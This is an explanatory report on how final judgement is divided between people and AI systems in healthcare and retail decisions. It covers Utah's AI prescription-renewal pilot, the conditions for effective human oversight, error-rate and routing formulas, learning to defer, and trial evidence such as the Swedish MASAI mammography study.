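# Human final judgement in AI-supported healthcare, consumer goods and e-commerce decisions

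## How decisions are shared between people and AI

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now take part in many decisions that people used to make alone. They read mammograms, assess requests for insurance cover, set shop prices and suspend sellers from online marketplaces. In most of these settings a person still has a part in the decision, often because a law or company policy requires it, but the size of that part varies widely. *Final judgement* is the authority to settle a decision, including the power to reject what the AI recommends. Who holds this authority, and whether they can use it, depends on how an organisation divides the work.

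One routine clinical decision is whether to renew a prescription for a patient who has taken the same blood pressure tablets for two years and has no refills left. In *Utah Becomes the First State to Let AI Handle Prescription Refills*, Doctronic, a company whose AI handles renewals in the US state of Utah, argues that this takes little clinical judgement if nothing has changed. The American College of Physicians (ACP) is more cautious. In a letter to the chair of Utah's medical licensing board, it pointed out that a doctor may have to ask about new symptoms, check laboratory results and look for clashes with other medicines. A refill request is also sometimes when somebody notices that a patient is getting worse.

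In the retail example, a planner at a supermarket chain handles a weekly stock order and must decide how many cases of yoghurt one shop receives next week. Software forecasts the sales, subtracts what the shop already has and recommends 40 cases. The planner may know about a school holiday or a broken fridge that is missing from the data. People can share either decision with an AI in four ways.

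| Arrangement | Blood pressure renewal | Weekly stock order |
|---|---|---|
| The AI advises | The AI summarises the record and suggests a 90-day renewal. The physician decides and writes the prescription. | The software shows its figure of 40 cases. The planner works out an order and enters it. |
| The AI acts after approval | The AI prepares the renewal, which goes to the pharmacy only once a physician approves it. | The software drafts the order, which goes to the supplier only once the planner approves it. |
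| The AI acts while a person monitors | The AI sends the renewal to the pharmacy. A physician watches the renewals and can stop or reverse one. | The software places the order on Sunday night. The planner watches a list of unusual orders and can cancel until the lorry leaves. |
| The AI acts alone | The AI sends the renewal and no clinician looks at it. | The software places the order and no planner looks at it. |

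With a *human in the loop*, a person must make or approve each decision before it takes effect, so the AI either only advises or acts after approval. A *human on the loop* monitors the AI as it acts and can step in. When the AI acts alone, people are out of the loop, at least for the individual case.

These labels are coarse. "In the loop" covers both a physician who writes the prescription, and so has to form a view of the patient, and one who can approve a prepared prescription with a click. Monitoring varies even more, because how useful it is depends on how much time is left to reverse a decision. The planner can cancel an order until the lorry leaves, but a physician cannot take back a tablet that the patient has swallowed. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, notes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*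 (2025) that when reviewers check a sample of past decisions, the harm may already have happened by the time they find it.

Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals is meant to move from human approval of each request to monitoring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic Final Agreement* (2026), signed in October 2025, allows the AI to renew existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days but not to start a new drug or change a treatment. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system then checks the details against Surescripts, a network that carries electronic prescriptions. About three months into the pilot, a licensed practitioner still had to authorise every request, according to the office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Under the plan described in Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine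 with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards.

An *override* is a human decision that replaces or changes what the AI recommended. Some overrides will reflect the doctor's judgement more than an error by the AI, because two doctors can disagree about the same case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* covers the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and Doctronic's reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. In the other 9 percent, the reviewer wanted more information before renewing, but a second physician who looked at these cases mostly disagreed with the first. Reviewers also thought the AI was too cautious in 31 percent of the cases where it had declined to renew. The sample is small and the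 doctors work with the company, so the percentages may not hold up, but the cases still show that doctors can disagree about a renewal.

A *sign-off* is a person's formal approval of an output, whether or not that person examined it. The Utah agreement allows a minimal form of sign-off. The state's licensing division agrees not to pursue a clinician who relies on the AI and whose only part in a prescription renewal is to be the named prescriber. The name gives the pharmacist someone to call, but it is not evidence that anyone reviewed the renewal.

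The practice of grading how people and machines share decisions comes from engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms, and set out ten levels of automation. At level one the human does the whole job. At level five the computer selects an action and carries it out if the human approves. At level six it warns the human in time to stop the action, and otherwise goes ahead. At level ten the computer decides whether to act and whether to tell anyone.

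The phrase "in the loop" comes from remotely operated machines, where signals run from the sensors to a controller and commands run back to the motors, so an operator can be part of the circuit. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that a decision system usually has no such return path. They add that the phrase lumps together many separate design choices, such as whether the person sees the machine's suggestion before or after forming a view. They are right that it describes very little, but it does specify whether an output can take effect before a person has acted.

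### What a reviewer needs

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as people monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce risk. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, so a reviewer's presence alone is not enough. The least demanding version is handover, where a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Error detection is harder because the reviewer has to recognise a bad output that may look like all the others. What Gaube and colleagues call synergy is harder still, because the reviewer has to correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone well enough that the person and AI together do better than either would alone.

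Oversight can also extend beyond a single case. A radiologist who corrects an AI-written report provides real-time oversight, while a developer who notices that the tool's accuracy is drifting and retrains it provides systemic oversight. A compliance officer may also enforce legal or contractual requirements. People can therefore oversee even an ordering system that acts alone every night by reviewing a month of results and changing its settings, although they cannot correct the orders it has already placed.

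*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) gives four conditions that a human reviewer must meet for oversight to work. The reviewer needs the power to change the outcome (causal power), the information to see an error (epistemic access), the time and skill to act on it (self-control), and a reason to care (fitting intentions). The EDPS builds on the same list.

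Power is the easiest to grant on paper. Sterz and colleagues warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to make a difference, like a stop button that does not work. The planner's cancel button is a pseudo-option if the warehouse packs the order before the planner starts work. Managers can produce the same effect without changing the software. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers were allowed to override it, but according to the EDPS, some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The lack of a real choice can also change how overseers see their own role. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment about a drone crash in which participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected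 to the crash, than participants who had one.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish between the relevant cue being unavailable, the reviewer not noticing it, and the reviewer misinterpreting it. A physician whose screen shows the drug, the dose and the patient's answers cannot spot a worrying kidney test result stored elsewhere. The planner more often has trouble interpreting information. Knowing that a promotion starts on Monday is useful only if the planner also knows whether the forecast already includes it. If it does, any extra cases the planner adds for the promotion count it twice.

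Overseeing an AI takes time and skill, which organisations cut first. A physician who has to clear 120 renewals an hour has 30 seconds for each, however careful the written procedure. IBM's Watson for Oncology, a system that recommended cancer treatments, depended on oncologists to catch its mistakes. The EDPS reports that many of them lacked the time, the tools or the understanding of the system to challenge it confidently. Boredom also weakens oversight. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. Skill can also fade. Gaube and colleagues note that people who rely on an AI get less practice at the task they are supposed to be checking.

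Reviewers also need a reason to care, which depends on their working conditions as well as their character. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, matched tax records against the income that welfare recipients had reported and sent out debt notices where the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices. According to the EDPS, they had the power and understanding to override the system in theory, but many processed notices without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume. The EDPS also cites experiments on hiring and lending by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, with 1,400 professionals. Participants were no more inclined to follow an AI designed to reduce bias than one without that design, and they tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) describes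 motivation as something employers can partly build into the job, by making the work satisfying and its contribution visible. In retail, a stock planner whose boss complains only about empty shelves has good reason to add a few cases to every order, even when the order was already right.

Sterz and colleagues reach their four conditions by argument, and the EDPS chose its cases to illustrate failure, so neither source measures how much each condition contributes. The conditions are still a persuasive list of things to look for. The Polish advisers and the Robodebt staff had very different problems, but an organisation chart would have shown a responsible human in both cases.

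### The nominal human in the loop

Wilson and colleagues use the word "humanwashing", modelled on "greenwashing", to criticise how companies and public bodies announce that a human is in the loop. The announcement reassures patients, customers and regulators, but nobody has to specify what the human does or show that it helps. They draw on the researcher Ben Green, who argues that such policies rest on an unexamined assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. He also argues that the policies create a loophole that lets an agency adopt a flawed algorithm and avoid answering for the harm by pointing to the reviewer.

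A reviewer who checks in name only may be worse than none. The EDPS warns that organisations which count on people to catch defects may put less effort into testing the system beforehand. If everyone involved knew that no one was really checking, organisations would face more pressure to test the system before using it.

*Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a literature review for the French data protection authority, describes a banking case. Employees formally decided who received credit, but they relied on a score from the German company SCHUFA. In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union treated the scoring itself as an automated decision.

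Nominal reviewers are hard to distinguish from good ones. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 percent of cases. The officers may have been rubber-stamping, but the EDPS concedes that sensible officers could also agree this often with a tool that is usually right. Distinguishing the two would require data on what the officers did when the system was wrong, which the agreement rate does not provide.

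### Two ways to fail

Reviewers who have a real say in a decision can still misuse it by trusting the AI too much or too little. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough checking, even when it is wrong, as when a physician approves a renewal that should have prompted a blood test. *Algorithm aversion* is the tendency to reject or change an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement, as when a planner changes a correct recommendation of 40 cases to 55. Barot finds studies that support each tendency, so telling all reviewers to trust the AI more, or less, will be wrong for some of them.

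Mistakes in healthcare and retail also differ in how serious they are and how soon people notice them. A clinical error can do irreversible harm to a patient, who isn't helped by good average results across other prescription renewals. Stock and price errors are numerous, but most are small and show up quickly. A planner can see by the following week whether the yoghurt sold out or went off. A physician who renews the wrong tablet may not hear about the harm for months, if at all.

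## When a human check lowers the error rate and when it raises it

A reviewer can correct the AI's errors but also introduce new ones. Three rates determine which effect is larger. The AI's error rate, *e*, is the share of its outputs that are wrong. The *catch rate*, *d*, is the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects. The *false-overturn rate*, *f*, is the share of the AI's correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes.

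The reviewer misses a share 1 − d of the AI's errors, so e(1 − d) of all outputs stay wrong. The AI was right in the other 1 − e of cases, and the reviewer spoils a share f of those, which adds (1 − e)f. Together:

error rate after review = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

Without review, the error rate would be e. Review lowers it only when the errors it removes, e·d, exceed the errors it adds, (1 − e)·f.

A fairly careful reviewer can still raise the error rate, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an AI decides 10,000 prescription renewals and gets 4 percent of them wrong. A physician checks them all, corrects half of the errors and wrongly changes 3 percent of the correct decisions. This leaves 200 of the AI's 400 errors and adds 288 new ones (3 percent of 9,600), for a total of 488, so the error rate rises from 4 percent to 4.88 percent. If the physician still caught half of the errors,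 review would lower the error rate only if the physician wrongly changed less than about 2.1 percent of the correct decisions (200 out of 9,600).

The condition gets harder to meet as the AI improves, because the reviewer has fewer errors to find and more correct outputs to spoil.

| AI's error rate (e) | If d is 50%, review helps only when f is below | If f is 3%, review helps only when d is above |
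|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12.5% | 12% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 27% |
| 4% | 2.1% | 72% |
| 1% | 0.5% | no catch rate is high enough |

d and f can change along with e. Reviewers may learn that the AI is usually right and leave more of its outputs alone. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the clots it flagged at first and 12 percent by the second year. The drop would have lowered f if most of the flags were right, but the radiologists may also have stopped catching some of the wrong ones.

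The errors that a more accurate AI still makes can also be harder to see. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and Shuggi (2026) gave 801 people pairs of faces that commercial face recognition software had wrongly matched. Reviewers caught some of these errors, but they did worse when the software was on a stricter security setting. This may be because a stricter setting filters out the easy mistakes and leaves the lookalikes. If so, making an AI more accurate can reduce both the number of errors and the share of them that a person catches.

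The formula counts every error as equally bad, so a review that raises the error rate may still be worthwhile if it removes the dangerous errors. It also assumes that the reviewer replaces a wrong output with a right one. For a stock order, someone must first decide what counts as wrong, since hardly any forecast is exactly right.

### What makes a pair better than either member

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, use the word *complementarity* for what Gaube and colleagues call synergy. Complementarity is only possible if the person and the AI make different errors. If a physician and an AI get the same cases wrong, neither can correct the other. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 written cases, in which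 mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than groups of only people or only AI models, because their mistakes differed and partly cancelled out. That result comes from pooling several opinions, though, not from one person checking one AI.

People and AI often make different errors because one has information the other lacks. The yoghurt planner knows about the broken fridge, and the software can compare years of sales for every shop in the chain. Gonzalez and colleagues point out that people also have practical knowledge from experience that helps them interpret unfamiliar situations, while AI is better at checking consistently and recalling large amounts of information.

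A human check helps only if the person can tell who is right when they and the AI disagree. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures this ability only in cases where the person's first answer differs from the AI's. It compares how often people switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right with how often they switch when it is wrong. If the two rates are equal, people cannot tell which answer is better.

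A skin disease study by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, has enough detail to fill in the whole formula. In it, 46 physicians gave 736 answers to multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer with the sources it cited and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 percent to 82.6 percent. The published counts imply that the AI was right 87.5 percent of the time, so e was 12.5 percent, and that d was about 34 percent and f about 10 percent.

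If we treat the physicians as reviewers of the AI, they corrected 31 of its 92 errors and replaced 67 of its correct answers with wrong ones. In 61 of those 67 cases, the physician had started with a wrong answer and did not adopt the AI's right one. In the other six, the physician had also started with the right answer but changed it to a wrong one.

The physicians and the AI often erred on different cases. Both were wrong at first in only 44 of the 736 cases, so a physician who always picked the better answer would have been right in 94 percent of them. But the physicians had no reliable way to pick. They switched to the AI's answer in 64 percent of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, but also in 35 percent of the cases where it was wrong and they were right.

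The cited sources made some of these choices worse. In 23 cases, a physician had the right answer, the AI had a wrong one, and the physician thought that a source supported the AI. The physician gave up the right answer in 15 of these cases, compared with 2 of the 25 in which no source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not vary the quality of the sources experimentally. Still, a source about the right disease can seem to support an answer that it does not establish.

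People can also give an AI too little weight. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a randomised study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI did better than 78 percent of them on a standard measure of diagnostic accuracy, but showing them its results did not improve their performance on average. The researchers thought the radiologists had discounted the AI's results too heavily.

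### What the pooled experiments show

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known attempt to combine this evidence, but it is now mostly of historical interest because it covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Differences were measured with Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the spread of the scores so that different tasks can be compared on one scale. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23, 95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

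On average, a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when the task was to choose from a fixed set of options (g = −0.27). The average was positive for tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image (g = 0.19), but it came from only 34 results, and the true effect could easily be zero. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Most decisions covered by this report, from reading a scan to refusing a claim, are choices from a fixed set.

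It mattered even more whether the people or the AI were better to begin with. Where people were better, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), and where the AI was better, the pair did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier study, in both of which the AI was right 73 percent of the time. People spotted fake hotel reviews with 55 percent accuracy alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all its answers. They classified pictures of birds with 81 percent accuracy alone and 90 percent with the AI. Since e was 27 percent in both tasks, the difference must come from d and f. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If they are right, human review loses much of its value when the AI becomes better at the task than the reviewers.

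In a newer synthesis, *AutoAnalysis*, the same team (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and code experiments with generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The October 2026 run covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Human-AI pairs again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 results allowed the second comparison, because most experimenters never tested the AI alone. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways.

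Both syntheses set a demanding standard. A hospital may not know in advance whether its physicians or its AI will do better, and the law may not let it use the AI alone. If a physician must decide anyway, the relevant comparison is with physicians working alone, and by that measure AI usually helps. The same comparison is misleading when a company uses it to argue that the physician's check makes the AI safer.

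### Clinicians, AI and the two together

In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies published between January 2015 and October 2025, of which 121 reported positive findings. These findings don't necessarily contradict the pooled experiments. Most of the comparisons were with clinicians working without AI, which is an easier test than comparison with the AI alone, and some of the benefits were faster work or greater acceptance by staff. Of the 67 diagnostic studies that compared clinicians with and without AI, 36 also reported the AI's performance alone. Strong and colleagues did not formally assess the studies' risk of bias, and they warn that the literature probably over-represents positive findings.

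Very few of the studies followed what happened to patients. Of the 26 studies on treatment decisions, where one would most expect such follow-up, only four used patient-level clinical outcomes. These included asthma attacks, deaths from sepsis, deaths after a heart procedure and complications of surgery. Most of the other studies followed events only up to the clinician's decision.

The pooled clinical evidence on language models is even more limited. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the literature up to June 2025 and found ten eligible studies. They could use only two of these to estimate diagnostic accuracy, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out either large harm or large benefit. In studies that also tested the AI alone, adding a clinician did not always improve on the AI's results.

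Three smaller studies, shown in the table beside the skin disease study, give a sense of the range of results. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compares scores for the handling of five cases. *Deep learning-based automated detection of fetal corpus callosum abnormalities in prenatal ultrasound* concerns scans that may show a missing connection between the two halves of a baby's brain. In *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, 30 healthcare professionals rated the medical validity of explanations about end-of-life care.

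| Task and measure | AI alone | Clinicians alone | Clinicians and AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease questions, share correct | 87.5% | 70.8% | 82.6% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine cases, mean score | 33.80 | 28.97 | 33.62 |
| Fetal brain scans, share correct (senior clinicians) | 97% | 96.8% | 98.1% |
| End-of-life explanations, share rated 4 or higher | 53.3% | 64.6% | 85.4% |

On the skin disease questions, AI alone did best, and giving physicians the final decision lowered accuracy by about five percentage points. The AI ran on Llama-4 Scout, an open-weight model, and was not particularly strong. The same system running on GPT-5 answered 93 percent of a larger set of such questions correctly. In the Chinese medicine cases, involving physicians made no measurable difference to quality compared with AI alone.

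The AI and clinicians together did best on the fetal scans, but the clinicians did not have final judgement, because the result was an equal-weight average of the AI's probability and the senior clinician's stated confidence. The lead was also only about one percentage point, and the figures come from somewhat different sets of images. Working together helped most clearly with the explanations. This fits the earlier finding about creative tasks, since a physician can keep the good parts of a draft and rewrite the rest, which is impossible with a yes-or-no answer.

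### What test cases leave out

In most of these tests, the physician and the AI work from the same written description, for which someone has already asked the questions and chosen the relevant findings. A physician in a clinic can notice that the patient is short of breath, or ask why the tablets ran out early. Gathering such information is one of the main reasons to have a physician there, so tests that leave this out probably understate what a good reviewer adds.

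Tests can also make reviewers look more accurate than they would be in practice. Chanda and colleagues made each physician commit to an answer and judge every source before deciding whether to change it. Few physicians working through a queue of 120 renewals an hour would do that. The mix of cases can be artificial too. Half of the fetal scans in the comparison showed the abnormality, far more than a clinic would see, so the error rates may not apply in a clinic.

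AI support can make physicians more accurate overall but more confident when they are wrong. *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that 76 physicians completed. Those with the AI and a web search diagnosed 49.4 percent of the test cases correctly, against 28.0 percent for those with a web search alone. But when physicians with the AI were wrong, they reported high confidence in 65.9 percent of cases, compared with 27.1 percent in the other group. In a clinic, a physician who is sure of a wrong diagnosis may not order another test. The trial had no AI-only group, so it cannot show whether the physicians improved on the AI's own answers.

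Records from real practice avoid the artificial cases, but they rarely show which diagnosis was correct. The lung clot study covers more than 100,000 scans. The number of scans rose by 16 percent and each radiologist's monthly volume nearly doubled, with no change in patient mortality. When a radiologist diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the AI agreed in 54 percent of cases that the second scan showed no clot. In some of these cases, the radiologist may have been wrong to overrule the AI. In others, the first diagnosis may have been correct and the clot may have dissolved under treatment before the second scan. Goldsmith-Pinkham's figures cannot be used to tell these cases apart.

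## Choosing which cases go to a person

To work out which decisions are worth a reviewer's time, a company has to add costs to the error rates. Let *L* be the harm from an AI error that nobody catches, *M* the harm when a reviewer wrongly changes a correct output, and *k* the cost of reviewing one case, including any delay. Reviewing a case is worthwhile when:

e·d·L > (1 − e)·f·M + k

The left side is the average harm that review prevents. The right side is the average harm that review causes, plus what it costs. The table applies the rule to two examples with invented numbers.

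| | Sales forecast for one product | Prescription renewal |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate (e) | 5% | 1% |
| Catch rate (d) | 60% | 60% |
| False-overturn rate (f) | 5% | 2% |
| Harm of an uncaught error (L) | €40 | $20,000 |
| Harm of a wrong override (M) | €40 | $500 |
| Cost of one review (k) | €2 | $10 |
| Harm prevented per case | €1.20 | $120 |
| Harm caused plus cost of review | €3.90 | $19.90 |
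| Worth reviewing? | No | Yes |

Reviewing the forecast loses €2.70 each time. Even a planner who caught every error and never spoiled a correct forecast would only break even, because errors and reviews each cost an average of €2 per forecast.

The physician who reviews renewals introduces more errors than they fix, raising the error rate from 1 percent to about 2.4 percent. Review is still worthwhile because a typical new error costs $500, perhaps for an unnecessary appointment, while a typical error that the physician removes would have cost $20,000. The $20,000 figure is the weak point because it averages many harmless mistakes with a few that might kill someone. If the true average were below about $3,300, review would cost more than it saved.

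*Routing* is the rule for which cases the AI settles alone and which go to a person. Rearranging the formula gives the risk of error above which a case should go to a person: (f·M + k) / (d·L + f·M). With the numbers in the table, that is about 15 percent for a forecast and 0.17 percent, or one in 600, for a renewal. The planner can therefore skip the forecasts for ordinary weeks and review the one for a new product launch. If the launch forecast has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, review prevents €7.20 of harm at a cost of €3.40.

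### Routing by confidence, and learning to defer

To use such a threshold, a company needs to estimate the risk of error in each case, usually from the AI's own confidence score. That score has to be calibrated. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) defines calibration to mean that answers given with 90 percent confidence are right 90 percent of the time. Calibration is hard to check at the confidence levels that matter for prescriptions, because confirming that 99.9 percent confidence means one error in 1,000 takes many thousands of cases with known outcomes.

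A confidence score also contains no information about the person who would take over. If an X-ray is blurred, the AI may be unsure, but the radiologist may do no better. *Learning to defer* addresses this by training a model to hand over the cases that a person handles better. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) trace the idea to Chow's 1957 work on classifiers that can decline to answer. In 2018, Madras and colleagues accounted for what happens after the handover, and in 2020 Mozannar and Sontag worked out a sound way to train such a system.

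The system has two parts, a classifier that gives an answer and a "rejector" that decides whether to use that answer or hand the case to an expert. Developers train both on past cases for which they have the correct answer and the expert's answer. Ideally, the rejector hands over a case when the expert is at least as likely as the classifier to be right. For example, if the classifier has a 60 percent chance of being right about a blurred X-ray, the rejector uses its answer if radiologists get only half of such images right. If the classifier has a 90 percent chance of being right about a fracture, the rejector still hands over the case if radiologists get 97 percent of such cases right.

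The standard version treats all errors as equally harmful and the expert's time as free, so it leaves out L, M and k. It also assumes the expert is equally reliable all day. Mou and colleagues cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.74 percent of healthy women (the specificity) in the early morning and 71.70 percent in the late morning. A system trained on their average performance would send the late-morning radiologist too many cases.

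One way to choose which cases go to an expert is to consider, among other things, whether the expert's recent answers were right. This improved accuracy in tests on images, chest X-rays and hate speech, although the experts were simulated. It also depends on feedback, which is available only for the cases the expert received and may come late. In breast screening, a missed cancer can take two years to come to light, which is far too late for the system to adjust for a radiologist's tiredness on the day.

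### When the model is confident and wrong

Both methods let an error through if the model is sure of its answer. *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, a retrospective study of 13,896 examinations, suggests how often this might happen in mammography. The sample had far more cancers than a normal screening programme would see. If radiologists had skipped every examination that the AI scored 1 to 5 out of 10, they would have had 54 percent fewer to read, but they would have missed 15 of the 949 cancers that they found at screening.

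The same low scores covered 74 of the 305 cancers that came to light between screenings. Radiologists had read those images and missed the cancers too, and some of the tumours may not have been visible yet, so skipping the images would not have caused all 74 misses. For the routing decision, the 15 cancers are the better measure of what a reader would have added.

When conditions change, an AI can make a group of confident errors. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a drug manufacturer that used an AI to rate the risk of production incidents. The AI was trained on data from a sterile manufacturing site, but the company also used it at a packaging site. When a report lacked words such as "sterile", the AI rated the incident low or medium risk, but some of those incidents should have been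 rated high.

A company that sent only high-risk ratings to its quality team would have missed all the wrong ratings. This company sent every rating to the team, which approved them because each looked plausible. The error became visible only when somebody compared several months of ratings by site. Learning to defer would not have solved this either. Mou and colleagues' method adjusts to changes in the expert, but it assumes that the cases stay the same.

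Confidence is an even weaker guide for language models. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that calibrated thresholds work poorly for these models because their probabilities do not measure whether a statement is true. A fluent but wrong summary of a patient's record can therefore get a high score.

### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) tested a cautious form of routing, using the AI's score to decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram. Normally, two radiologists read every examination. The second reading is expensive relative to its benefit. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues cite an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women.

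Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, Transpara software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, but for scores of 8 to 10 they read the images before seeing the AI's marks on suspicious areas. The software also flagged the riskiest 1 percent, and the radiologists had instructions to call those women back for further tests unless the alarm was obviously false. A radiologist made the final decision in every case.

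*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the number of cancers found and the workload. The main result came in the two-year follow-up, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026), published in The Lancet in January 2026. It counted interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next round, or within two years if there was no next round.

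| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

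With AI support, radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings and found more cancers without raising more false alarms. Interval cancers fell by 12 percent, but the trial did not show that AI-supported screening prevented them. The fall may be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more, so the trial showed that AI-supported screening was not worse by that standard.

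The rise in sensitivity needs careful interpretation for the same reason. Based on the published rates, there were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the control group, 11 fewer with AI, while screening with AI found 76 more cancers. Some of the extra cancers might otherwise have surfaced years later, and some might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found 68 cancers in the AI group that had not spread into surrounding tissue, compared with 45 in the control group. Some such cancers never become dangerous, but about half of the increase was in high-grade ones, which are more worrying.

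MASAI tested routing, the marks and the visible score together, so it cannot separate the benefit of routing from that of the other two. Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the score. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms if they knew an examination was low-risk, and to miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high-risk. In the formula, the score was meant to change d and f as well as the number of readers. The researchers also warn that radiologists could come to rely on it too much over time. All the reading took place at one centre, with one AI system and one type of mammography machine, and nearly all the radiologists had more than two years' experience.

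A person still read every image in the study. In ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, Gommers says that the study does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI. But a health service might be tempted to leave some images unread, because in the interim results for the first 80,000 women, radiologists found only six cancers in the 30,464 examinations with scores of 1 to 7. At 50 examinations an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, that is about 100 hours of reading for each cancer found, compared with about four hours for scores of 8 and 9.

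Whether 100 hours is too much depends on what else the radiologists could do with the time. If they skipped the images, the screening programme would also need another way to pick up what the AI cannot detect. Among women with scores of 1 to 9, about a quarter of the recalls were due to symptoms the women had reported, such as a lump. A programme could send every woman who reports a symptom to a radiologist, whatever her score.

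*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which AI alone detected about as many cancers as standard double reading (ratio 0.98, 95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04). This makes it more realistic to leave images unread by a person than MASAI's results alone would indicate. But the reviewers advise against pooling the two trials because their research questions differed.

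### Tests that do not depend on confidence

A company can also route cases by facts it can establish without using the model's confidence, such as whether an error can be reversed. A planner can usually sell surplus yoghurt later in the week, but nobody can reverse an allergic reaction. An irreversible error has a large L in the formula, which justifies review even when errors are rare.

Reversibility is useful only if someone sees the error in time. An empty shelf is easy to notice, but a drug with slightly too little active ingredient looks like any other. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) raised this problem when it invited experts to a workshop on AI in medicine manufacturing in mid-2026. EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* asks how manufacturers should manage uses where defects are hard to detect but could seriously affect patients, and whether some critical decisions are beyond any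 combination of technical safeguards and human oversight. If a reviewer cannot see the defect either, d is close to zero, and the company needs a laboratory test more than human approval of the output.

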